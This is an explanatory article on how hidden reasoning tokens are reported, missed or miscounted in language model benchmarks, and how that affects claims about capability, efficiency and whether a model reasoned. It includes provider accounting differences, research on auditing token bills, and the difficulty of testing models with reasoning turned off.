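# Measuring reasoning in language model evaluations when hidden reasoning tokens are uncounted

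## What does a benchmark score say about reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers, researchers and governments compare these models mainly with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Many benchmarks are meant to test reasoning with mathematics problems, logic puzzles or programming tasks, and readers often take a high score on one as evidence that the model reasons well.

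It has become harder to infer reasoning from a benchmark score. Current models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and several companies that sell access to them hide this work from customers. An evaluator may receive a short, correct answer and have little idea how much work the model did first, or whether it did any.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. To produce a token, the network converts all the text so far into numbers, passes them through a fixed sequence of layers, and predicts the next token from the final layer's output. One such run is called a forward pass. In a standard model, each pass produces one new token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial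 Depth*).

Token counts are a natural measure of how much work went into an answer. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of school examinations, uses them because each generated token corresponds to one forward pass and one billed unit. The measure is rough, because models split text into tokens differently, and *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a token count is not the same as computing operations, time, energy or price. How well token counts measure work also depends on the design of the network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) discusses proposed designs that carry internal numerical states from one step to the next without turning them into words. For such a model, the token count could badly understate the amount of reasoning.

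A standard model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass. It can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input to the next pass, where the calculation can continue. Intermediate reasoning written out before the answer is called a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that in the standard design, the chain of thought is the only way for the outputs of later layers to get back to earlier ones, so a long enough sequential calculation has to pass through it.

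A chain of thought can appear in the reply itself. In what the industry calls reasoning models, it goes into a separate stream, whose tokens are called reasoning tokens. The visible output is the text the user receives, excluding any hidden reasoning. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) shows with an openly published model that the reasoning is ordinary text between special markers, which a small program can use to separate it from the answer.

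OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's guide for developers, explains that its API does not show reasoning tokens, although they take up space in the context window and the company charges for them as output. A single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The guide's sample usage record lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens, leaving 162 that the user can read. Customers can also choose a reasoning effort, a setting that guides how much the model reasons without fixing the number of tokens. Reasoning tokens are uncounted when a usage record or published result leaves them out, and an evaluator may then know only the number of visible tokens, which is 162 in this example.

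### How an answer becomes a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems in a few words, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its score supports claims about the phenomenon.

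A benchmark score is never a perfect measure of reasoning ability. According to the article on AI model evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), an ability such as doing mathematics can only be inferred from performance on some task. A model may perform well without having the ability, or perform badly for reasons that have little to do with it, such as trouble with the format.

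A benchmark score depends on a scorer and a harness as well as on the model. The scorer, which can be software, another model or a person, turns an output into a mark. *Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software, lists the common kinds. Some look for the correct answer at a given place in the output, some extract whatever follows a label such as "ANSWER:", and some ask a second model for a judgement. The harness is the surrounding software, which, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, supplies the instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. It can also set limits, and UK AISI's *Tutorial* mentions caps on messages, tokens, time and cost.

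### One problem, three routes

Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* is a ready-made version of the benchmark. Its documentation includes a problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model must calculate how much she makes a day. Nine eggs remain, so the answer is $18. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem step by step and put its answer on the last line after the word "ANSWER".

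A model may work through the problem in steps, writing that 16 minus 3 is 13, that 13 minus 4 is 9, and that 9 times 2 is 18. It generates each token in a separate forward pass, and it has already written the 9 by the time it reaches the multiplication. No single pass has to do more than one small piece of arithmetic. The calculation is the same whether the steps appear in the visible output or in hidden reasoning tokens.

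A model may also give the number straight away. The network then has to do the arithmetic internally, as the quantities in the question pass through its layers, by the time it outputs "18". It might subtract 3 and then 4, or add them and subtract 7, but the reply wouldn't show which. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model's strategies as encoded in the billions of computations behind each word it writes, and as inscrutable even to its developers.

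Alternatively, the training data may have included the problem. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and copies of its questions and answers are easy to find online. If a model was trained on one of them, the words about Janet and her ducks may be enough to produce "18" without any subtraction. Changing the number of eggs to 17 would test this. The correct answer would then be $20, which a model that calculates can still reach, while a model that only recalls would still answer 18. On the original wording, both would give the same answer. Visible working doesn't settle the matter, because the dataset includes worked solutions that a model can also recite.

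If the provider hides the reasoning tokens, the evaluator receives the same thing in every case:

| Route | Where the answer comes from | Visible output | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Many forward passes, with intermediate results in hidden reasoning tokens | ANSWER: 18 | Correct |
| Computation in a single forward pass | Arithmetic inside the layers, with nothing written down | ANSWER: 18 | Correct |
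| Recall | An association formed in training | ANSWER: 18 | Correct |

The Inspect Evals scorer for GSM8K gives full marks to any reply whose final answer matches the correct one, however the model reached it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, judged its models the same way. Even when the working is visible, a reply with a mistake in its second line gets full marks if it ends with the right answer. GSM8K is typical in this respect, as 81.3% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on exact matching.

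Scoring only the final answers is sensible for many purposes, since someone who wants correct sums may not care how the model produced them. It becomes a problem when the percentage of correct answers is used to support a claim about how the model reached them.

### What people want to know from a score

People use the same benchmark score to judge at least three things: what the model can do in a given setup, how efficiently it does it, and whether it reasoned at all. Uncounted reasoning tokens affect each judgment differently.

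A benchmark score comes closest to answering the question of capability, provided the answer includes the setup. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity it measures as a model's expected success rate under a stated protocol, with a given distribution of tasks, information, environment, harness and budget. A measured score estimates success in that configuration, not a fixed property of the model. The budget is a limit on the total number of reasoning and answer tokens.

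Missing token counts do limited harm when a score is used to judge a single model. If a service answers 90% of a set of problems correctly at its default settings, a customer with similar problems and the same settings can expect a similar result, however much hidden reasoning that takes. Missing counts are a bigger problem when comparing two models. Suppose one scores 80% using 20,000 tokens per problem, and the other scores 75% using 2,000. The five-point gap might reflect a better model or ten times as much reasoning, and without the counts an evaluator can't tell that the models used different amounts. A tenfold difference in tokens is realistic. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) notes that reasoning models may generate orders of magnitude more tokens than other models on the same benchmark.

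The obvious remedy is a matched budget, which gives every model the same number of tokens, counted the same way. Evaluators should still report actual use, since a model can stop well short of its budget. Yang and colleagues publish the tokens and money spent alongside accuracy. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is less strict about equal conditions. It calls for the same scoring for all models but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. In either case, it says evaluators should report the reasoning effort they used. That seems right, but an effort setting is no substitute for a token count, because "high" may mean different numbers of tokens for different models.

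Efficiency cannot be read from accuracy at all. A model that needs 500 tokens for a problem and one that needs 10,000 behave very differently in use, as Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out, even if they get the same problems right. Their basic measure is the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens:

efficiency = 1,000 × (share of answers correct) ÷ (mean tokens generated per problem)

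Leaving tokens out of the count inflates a score measured in correct answers per token. A hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time, and whose average response matches the token counts in OpenAI's sample record, would give about 0.76 correct answers per 1,000 tokens if all 1,186 output tokens were counted. Counting only the 162 visible tokens would raise the score to about 5.6, more than seven times as high, with no change in the model's behaviour. Kaiser and colleagues use the totals that providers report, which usually cover both reasoning and the answer. They concede that these totals may not capture all hidden reasoning, so they describe their measure as visible-output efficiency.

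The hardest question is whether the model reasoned at all, partly because people disagree about what reasoning is. For contested concepts, Bean and colleagues recommend at least stating what the concept excludes, and they give the example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. By that standard, calculating Janet's earnings counts as reasoning whether or not the model writes out the calculation, but recalling the answer does not. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these three cases. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers nonetheless often report a good result on a mathematics benchmark as if it showed a general ability to reason mathematically.

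A reliable token count would help narrow down how a model reached its answer. If the model produced no tokens before answering, it did not reason in writing, so it either computed the answer inside the network or recalled it. If it produced 2,000, it wrote something, though it may already have had the answer. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* similarly notes that the reasoning a model displays is not necessarily a faithful account of how it reached its prediction. Without the count, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model wrote anything before answering, and may mistake a short reply that followed thousands of hidden tokens for one computed entirely inside the network.

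### What can move a score while ability stays the same

Engineers run into a practical version of this problem all the time. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers who watch a benchmark score shift by a few percentage points and have no idea why. A change in the model's underlying ability is one possible reason, but there are four others to consider:

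- Reasoning length matters because a model with room for more tokens can often solve problems that it would get wrong in a shorter attempt.
- Hidden reasoning can raise the score of a model that appears to answer at once, with nothing in the visible output to account for the gain.
- Memorisation lifts a score when there is contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the training data or in material the model could look up during the test.
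- Scoring can shift the result on its own, since a stricter or looser rule for extracting and matching answers may give the same output a different mark.

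## How are hidden reasoning tokens reported, and when do they go uncounted?

Providers that charge by the token have to count the tokens their models generate, and they normally report the count in a usage record attached to each response. This should make it easy to check whether reasoning length influenced a score. But an evaluator can end up without the count if the provider leaves it out of the record, software between the provider and the evaluator drops it, or the evaluation harness saves a different number.

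### One request from start to finish

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one request to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The prompt was a 130-token word problem about the speed of a ship. The model generated 2,624 reasoning tokens and then a 326-token answer. OpenAI returned the answer but withheld the reasoning.

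As in OpenAI's sample record, the output count already includes the reasoning tokens. This record lists 2,950 "completion" tokens, an older name for output tokens in OpenAI's interface, and its total of 3,080 is the prompt plus the completion. Adding the 2,624 reasoning tokens to the 2,950 would count them twice.

How much the evaluator learns depends on what the harness saves. If it saves only the completion total, the log includes the hidden tokens but doesn't show how many there were. If it saves only the answer and counts the tokens in that, the log shows 326 tokens, about a ninth of what the model generated. A published table that gives only accuracy omits token counts altogether.

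### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

All three companies withhold the full reasoning text. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. Competitors could train similar models on the text, attackers could use it to get around safety mechanisms, and the intermediate steps might leak private information.

OpenAI provides a summary of the hidden reasoning on request and lists the reasoning token count under `output_tokens_details`. Customers can also limit the number of tokens in a response, including reasoning tokens, visible output and a few formatting tokens that never appear in the text. Because of these formatting tokens, subtracting the reasoning count from the output total gives only an approximate length for the visible answer. Customers pay for the tokens the model generates, however high they set the limit, according to a reply in the OpenAI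 forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*.

A model can use its whole token budget on hidden reasoning before it starts its answer. The response then arrives marked as incomplete, with no visible text, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. An evaluator who counted only visible tokens would see a blank answer and record zero tokens for what may have been the model's longest attempt. OpenAI recommends that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

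Anthropic calls the hidden reasoning "thinking" and returns it in separate blocks. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a block contains either a summary or no readable text, depending on a display setting, and no setting returns the original. Empty blocks are the default on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each block also carries the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software can send back for the model to continue from. An empty block therefore indicates that the model reasoned. If the model decides that a request is too simple to need thinking, the response has no thinking block.

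Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the `thinking_tokens` field as the number of billed output tokens that were internal reasoning. If the harness streams the response, this breakdown comes only in the final usage update, so a harness that saves an earlier update instead will miss it.

Google's accounting is different. Firebase's *UsageMetadata interface*, part of the reference material for Google's app-development platform, lists `thoughtsTokenCount` as a separate entry from `candidatesTokenCount`, which covers the answer. LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, the documentation of a programming library that connects to Gemini, gives the formula:

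total = input + output + tool-use prompt + thoughts

Gemini's output count excludes thinking tokens, but a reply to Kashyap_Prajapati on Google's developer forum confirms that customers pay the output price for them. Hoque and colleagues report that the Gemini 2.5 models return summaries of their thinking text.

The difference matters as soon as someone puts the three companies in one table. Suppose a model from each used 1,000 reasoning tokens and wrote a 200-token answer:

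| Provider | Reasoning text returned | Field with the reasoning count | Output total in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None, or a summary on request | `reasoning_tokens` | About 1,200 |
| Anthropic | An empty block or a summary | `thinking_tokens` | About 1,200 |
| Google | A summary (Gemini 2.5) | `thoughtsTokenCount` | 200, with the 1,000 listed separately |

An evaluator who copied the output totals would conclude that the Gemini model had done the job with a sixth of the tokens.

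### Why the visible text gives the wrong figure

When the count is missing, it can't be reliably estimated from a summary of the reasoning, because the summary's length has no fixed relation to the reasoning's length. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, charges for the original tokens, and warns that the billed count will not match the text the customer sees. With the default setting on its recent models, no reasoning text is returned, so an estimate based on that text would be zero.

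OpenAI's documentation includes a sample summary for a question asking for the capital of France. The summary is nearly 80 words long, and the answer is six words long. A reader could not work out from either length how many reasoning tokens the model used.

The length of the answer is not a much better guide to the length of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate reasoning length from only the lengths of the question and the answer. The examples came from openly published DeepSeek models, whose reasoning is visible, so the true counts were known. The network's estimate fell within 33% of the true count for 68% of general questions, but for only 45% of coding and medical questions and 27% of mathematics problems. An evaluator using a rule of thumb instead of a network trained on thousands of examples would presumably do worse.

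### When the count is missing or wrong

Google's compatibility layer for the Gemini API lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Google's models. A user of Google's developer forum found that this layer left out the reasoning token count, and posted a usage record in *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*. The record lists 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175, which leaves 142 tokens unlabeled.

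Those 142 tokens are very probably reasoning. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility*, the total includes input, output and thinking. Gemini's formula also includes tool-use prompts, but the posted record shows no sign of tool use. If the 142 are reasoning, the model generated 160 tokens, and the completion count includes only 18 of them. A measure such as correct answers per 1,000 tokens would be almost nine times too high if it used that count.

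The same user posted a record for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. It lists 14 prompt tokens, 21 completion tokens and 78 reasoning tokens, which add up to the reported total of 113. The fields have OpenAI's names, but the completion count follows Google's convention and excludes reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's includes them. Subtracting reasoning tokens from completion tokens gives the approximate length of the answer in an OpenAI record, but here it would give minus 57.

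Sources conflict on whether Gemini's output count includes thinking tokens. A forum reply to Ilias_Efstathiou, in *2.5 Pro Preview API*, states that it covers both the final answer and the thinking, in which case adding the two counts would double-count the thinking. But in the Vertex record, an output count of 21 can't contain 78 reasoning tokens, and the total of 113 is only correct if the two counts are separate. The reply also concerned an early version of a different model and conflicts with Google's own field definitions, so it is safer to treat the counts as separate. Readers can test this on any record by checking which sum produces the total.

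Checking the sum doesn't catch every reporting error. The forum thread *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?* contains two usage records from November 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that Google hosts on Vertex AI. The user sent the same question at low and high reasoning effort. The model's reasoning was one short sentence at low effort and several hundred words at high effort. Both responses included the reasoning text, but both usage records reported zero reasoning tokens.

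| Record | Prompt | Completion | Reasoning, as reported | Total | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 130 | 2,950 | 2,624, inside completion | 3,080 | 0 |
| Gemini, compatibility layer | 15 | 18 | No entry | 175 | 142 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Vertex AI | 14 | 21 | 78, outside completion | 113 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 84 | 612 | 0 | 696 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 84 | 2,067 | 0 | 2,151 | 0 |

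In the gpt-oss records, the prompt and completion counts add up exactly to the total, so the sum doesn't reveal an error. The completion count evidently includes the reasoning tokens, but the field for reasoning tokens reads zero. This is less misleading than the Gemini omission if the evaluator wants to measure total work, but more misleading if the evaluator wants to know whether the model reasoned before answering, because a zero suggests that it definitely did not. The error was detectable here because the reasoning text was visible, and an evaluator could count its tokens with the model's published tokenizer. If the reasoning had been hidden, there would have been no text to reveal the error.

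Neither thread records a fix, and it is unclear whether Google has since corrected either service. Users have reported similar gaps with later models:

- In *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, a Vertex AI user finds the thinking count present at medium and high thinking levels but missing at low. The previous version always included it.
- In *Batch Prediction*, the count is missing from large jobs run with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although every response carries a signature that the user takes as evidence of thinking.
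- In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a user of an outdated Google software library subtracts the labelled tokens from the total and finds about 2,300 left over. The user put the cost at about $0.05, where $0.001 was expected.

These are individual reports, and some of the faults may have been fixed since. But they show that a count can disappear when the model, setting or library version changes, so it's worth inspecting a raw record for every configuration in a test. The low-effort case is especially troublesome because many programs treat a missing number as zero, and a chart of accuracy against tokens would then show the low setting achieving its score with no reasoning. The log should keep a missing entry as missing, and distinct from a run in which the evaluator turned reasoning off.

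### Totals that do not measure the same thing

Even complete records can be hard to compare, since one figure may cover several pieces of work. OpenAI's recent models have a "pro" mode for difficult tasks, which combines all the model work behind the final answer into one total that the customer sees and is billed for. A total of 40,000 tokens could be one long line of reasoning or several shorter ones, and OpenAI doesn't say in its description how the mode divides the work. Although the total is a fair measure of cost, it doesn't reliably show how many steps the model took in sequence.

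Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje*, from the Spanish edition of its technical reference, notes that a request using tools on Anthropic's servers may call the model more than once. The token limit applies to each call, so the request's total output can exceed it. An evaluator who reports the limit as the budget would then understate how many tokens the model was allowed to use.

Long conversations can instead inflate the total. Most of Anthropic's current models keep the thinking from earlier turns, and Anthropic charges for it again as input. Suppose a model produces 5,000 thinking tokens in its first turn and the conversation continues for three more turns. Those tokens appear once as output and three times as input, so a harness that adds input and output together counts them as 20,000. To measure how much a model reasoned, the harness should count only newly generated tokens.

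The reported effort setting can also be misleading. OpenAI lets developers change reasoning effort partway through a conversation on some models, but the response still shows the setting from the original request. A log may therefore show "low" for answers the model produced at "high".

Token counts also differ between companies because their tokenizers split text differently. If two models each write 12,000 characters of reasoning, a tokenizer that averages four characters per token gives a count of 3,000, while one that averages three gives 4,000. An evaluator can recount visible text with a single tokenizer but can't do this for hidden text, so a matched token budget may still give one model room for a third more text than the other. Hoque and colleagues point out that even a single tokenizer does not guarantee a unique count, because different sequences of tokens can produce the same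 string. For instance, a model might write "reasoning" as one token or as "reason" and "ing".

Each harness then counts tokens in its own way. In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in five harnesses on tasks such as sorting records into folders. On one group of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.2 points below GPT-6.1 Sol while using about a fifth of the tokens. They caution that the counts come from each harness and are not fully comparable between harnesses. Comparisons within one harness are safer. When they raised GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort in the same harness, its token use rose by 12%, a difference that would mean little if the two runs had used different harnesses.

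Even a fivefold gap could be a bookkeeping error, since such errors can be large. In Anthropic's software for building agents, a single step by the model can produce several messages, each with a copy of the same usage figures. The documentation gives an example with four. A harness that adds up all four records four times that step's real usage, so the developer has to remove the duplicates by checking the identifier the messages share.

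To confirm reported token counts, an evaluator needs the provider's invoice, because a cost estimate based on the same counts cannot confirm them. The user who expected to pay $0.001 found the hidden tokens partly through the cost, but the dollar amount in a log may be only an estimate. Anthropic warns that its agent software estimates costs on the customer's side from a stored price list, and that these figures can differ from the actual charge.

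### Can the counts be trusted?

These checks can reveal a missing or misplaced count, but not a false one. The o4-mini record would still add up if OpenAI had claimed 1,000 more reasoning tokens and raised the other figures to match. Three research groups have simulated dishonest reporting to study whether a customer could detect it. None of the three groups accuses a provider of doing this.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose an audit in which the provider commits itself to a particular set of reasoning tokens without revealing most of them. It works as follows:

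1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It uses a program chosen by the auditor to convert each token, and each block, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together, a token's list and its block's list make up the token's fingerprint.
2. The provider turns every fingerprint into a short code, called a hash, which would change if the fingerprint did. It combines these codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains. The auditor receives this final code.
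3. If a customer questions a bill, the auditor requests a small sample of fingerprints and the neighbouring codes. From these it recalculates the final code. A match confirms that the sampled tokens belong to the set the provider committed to.
4. Two small neural networks then judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

The last step is necessary because a provider could pad the reasoning with junk before committing to it. The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and examines more if the scores are too low. If the scores are still too low after the auditor has examined every block, it flags the provider.

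CoIn detected 94.7% of inflated responses on average when fabricated tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but 40.1% when the provider forged 10% of the tokens. This weakness is tolerable for evaluation, because a 10% error would rarely change a conclusion about how much a model reasoned, while a fourfold error easily could.

The audit's network for comparing blocks with answers also wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes passages that contribute nothing to the answer. An honest provider that fails the audit may have to disclose its reasoning to show that it was honest. The bigger obstacle is that CoIn needs a trusted auditor and the provider's active cooperation, so an evaluator can't simply apply it to an existing service.

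Wang and colleagues designed PALACE to require less from the provider. It predicts the number of hidden tokens from the question and the visible answer, and flags a response if the reported number is too far from the prediction. It uses a small language model with separate adjustments for general, mathematical, coding and medical questions, and a second component selects which adjustment to use. Unlike the simple network that used only lengths, PALACE uses the content of the question and answer.

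With one of the models tried, PALACE's prediction was within 33% of the true count for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of coding problems. These figures measure prediction accuracy, so they can't be compared with CoIn's detection rates. They are too low to support an accusation based on one response. But errors partly cancel out over many responses, and the predicted total for a whole dataset was off by about 5% for general questions, 7% for mathematics, 8% for coding and 17% for medicine. This result is more useful to evaluators, who usually care about the total for a benchmark. PALACE depends on the provider releasing honest samples of its models' reasoning for it to train on.

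Hoque and colleagues argue that this dependence on the provider is a flaw in the whole approach. An auditor has to take some evidence on trust, and in these systems the provider supplies it. The provider also knows how the audit works and can often test a false report against it before submitting it. The audit therefore establishes less than it seems to. CoIn shows that a piece of reasoning is relevant to the answer, but not that the model generated it while answering. PALACE shows that a count is plausible for that kind of question, which can also be true of a false count.

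Their experiments support the argument. In the setting that CoIn was designed for, they inflated the number of reasoning tokens by an average of 1,469% without detection, enough to turn a $100 bill into one of about $1,569. CoIn's 94.7% therefore applies to the forms of padding that Sun and colleagues tried, and is little evidence of how CoIn would perform against a provider that has studied the audit. For PALACE, the largest average inflation was 247%, when the provider had tampered with the training data. Hoque and colleagues also examined a statistical audit for services that return the full reasoning text. Even there, they could overstate usage by about 51%, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

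Hoque and colleagues conclude that proof has to rest on evidence outside the provider's control, and suggest three possible sources: secure hardware that counts the tokens and signs a receipt, cryptographic proof that a given computation took place, or a third party that runs the model again. A secure counter would be enough on its own only when the text is visible. If the reasoning is hidden, a provider could feed the counter padding and get a valid receipt, so the receipt would also have to cover the model's computation. They did not build any of these remedies, and they acknowledge that the cost of running them at scale is an open problem. They tested only three audits, so a better one may exist. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, from August 2026, reports that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, which would in principle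 allow a comparison with billed counts.

This research is about overcharging, where a provider overstates the reasoning and so makes the model look inefficient. An evaluator's main worry is often that reasoning is understated, which makes a model look as if it needed little or no work. CoIn seems poorly suited to catching this, since a provider could commit to only part of the reasoning and every sampled token would still be genuine. Billing offers some protection, because a provider that understates the tokens on an invoice loses money. But there is no invoice for results that a company publishes from its own internal tests, so readers have only the company's word unless the model is open and they can run it and count the tokens themselves.

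## Can a model be tested with its reasoning turned off?

An evaluator can turn reasoning off on some models, but not on the strongest ones that OpenAI and Anthropic offer in late 2026. Even with reasoning turned off, a model can still reason in its visible answer or in the commands it sends to a tool. Evaluators who want a baseline without reasoning often have to force an immediate answer, and every way of doing that biases the score.

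### What the baseline is for

Testing a model with its reasoning turned off shows how much of its score depends on written reasoning. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark with ten answer choices per question. The model got 50.4% right with no reasoning and 76.8% right when it finished its reasoning, a difference of about 26 percentage points. The comparison needs only one run with reasoning and one without, so it works even if a provider hides the reasoning and doesn't report its length.

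The baseline also rules out written reasoning as the explanation for a correct answer, which leaves computation inside the network and recall.

A model with its hidden reasoning turned off can still reason in its visible output. The GSM8K prompt asks for a step-by-step solution, so the model would write its working there. This is a reasonable baseline for a customer deciding whether hidden reasoning is worth paying for. Measuring what the network can work out internally requires a no-chain-of-thought test, in which the model must answer without producing any reasoning tokens first.

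Ronacher describes how DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek's open models, turns reasoning off. It starts the model's reply with the marker that normally closes the reasoning, so the model continues as if it had already finished reasoning. Ronacher presumes that some commercial services do something similar, or block the marker that opens the reasoning. Either way, the setting blocks only the usual place for reasoning, so a model trained to work problems out in text can still do so elsewhere in its reply.

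### What late-2026 models allow

Requests to turn off reasoning now fail on many of the newest models. The table draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, Google's *Gemini thinking* and, for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026), a news report about Firebase's release notes.

| Model | What happens when a request asks for no reasoning |
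|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Error |
| GPT-5.5 | Works |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Error |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Error, but another setting stops thinking before the answer |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Works at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Works |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, through Firebase | Error; "low" is the lowest level |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No off setting |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No full off setting; "minimal" makes reasoning unlikely |
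| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Works, with a thinking budget of zero |

Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen generally available on November 12, 2026. According to Firerun, Firebase returns an error for the "minimal" reasoning level and for `thinkingBudget`, the older setting that turns reasoning off on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's own interface offers one level that Firebase lacks, but it is the highest.

When a request returns an error, the evaluator at least knows that the test did not run as planned. Results from Google's "minimal" level are harder to interpret. Google warns that this level does not guarantee that thinking is off, so some answers in a supposed baseline may follow a little reasoning. In the forum thread *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a user reports that a thinking budget of zero had no effect on that model. The same user measured a character error rate 18 points higher with thinking than without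 when transcribing images, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the score without reasoning is always lower.

The lowest available level is a poor substitute for turning reasoning off. In *thinkingLevel*, another thread on Google's forum, a user posted the record of a request at the "low" level in which the model responded to a 42-token prompt with 63,853 thinking tokens and no answer. The user counted 36 requests in two days that used between 60,000 and 65,000 thinking tokens. This is one customer's report and such runs may be rare, but they show that "low" doesn't impose a limit.

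Even when a model's reasoning can be turned off, doing so can change more than the reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 allow thinking to be disabled only at high effort or below, so an evaluator comparing a maximum-effort run with a run without thinking must also lower the effort for the second run. Anthropic describes effort as governing the work the model puts into the whole response, so the difference in scores would reflect both changes.

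Anthropic also warns that with thinking off, Claude Opus 5 sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs when the request also asks for output in JSON, a structured format. A harness would probably mark both as failures, which would lower the baseline and make reasoning look more valuable than it is.

### When the same request means something different

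Thinking is off by default in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on by default in Claude Sonnet 5, though a request can override either setting. A developer who changes only the model's name in an old test script that relies on the default therefore compares the older model without reasoning to the newer model with it. If the score rises, some of the gain may come from the changed default. The default changed in the same way between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

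This is hard to notice in the response, because Anthropic changed another default between the two Sonnet models. When thinking is on, Sonnet 4.6 returns a readable summary of it by default, while Sonnet 5 returns an empty thinking block. Sonnet 5's replies would therefore look normal in a harness that collects only text.

The changed default can also lower a score. Thinking tokens count towards the output limit, so a 500-token limit that was ample for Sonnet 4.6 might cut Sonnet 5 off before it answers. Google's defaults have changed too. Firerun reports that a request with no thinking level runs at medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash and at high on Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Specifying the thinking setting in every request avoids most of these surprises, since a model that no longer supports the setting will usually return an error.

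Software between the evaluator and the provider may also change a setting. Vercel's AI Gateway passes requests to several companies' models and, according to its documentation, translates a shared scale of effort levels for each provider. For the Gemini 3 family, it sends "low" as low and every other level as high, so an evaluator who asked for minimal reasoning would get high reasoning instead. Vercel advises customers to use Google's own setting when they want the minimal level.

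In the Vercel forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash*, a user reports that turning reasoning off removed the reasoning from the response, but that they could not get the model's non-thinking mode to work. An evaluator who checked only for reasoning text would have concluded that the setting had worked.

In tests with tools, thinking can also be turned off without the tester noticing. In Anthropic's system, a turn covers the model's whole response, including every tool call. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model may call a weather service, receive the result and then write its reply, all within one turn. If a harness changes the thinking setting between the tool call and the result, the API disables thinking for that request without returning an error, according to Anthropic.

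If a harness leaves thinking off while the model chooses a tool, then turns it on for the harder step of interpreting the result, the model still answers without thinking. The log would list thinking as on for that last step, and the score would understate what the model can do with reasoning. Turning thinking off partway through doesn't give a reliable no-reasoning baseline either, because the model may already have used reasoning to choose its tool. Anthropic recommends changing the setting only between turns and checking for thinking blocks. A missing block may indicate a fault, but the model may also skip thinking on an easy request.

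### "Non-thinking" models that reason anyway

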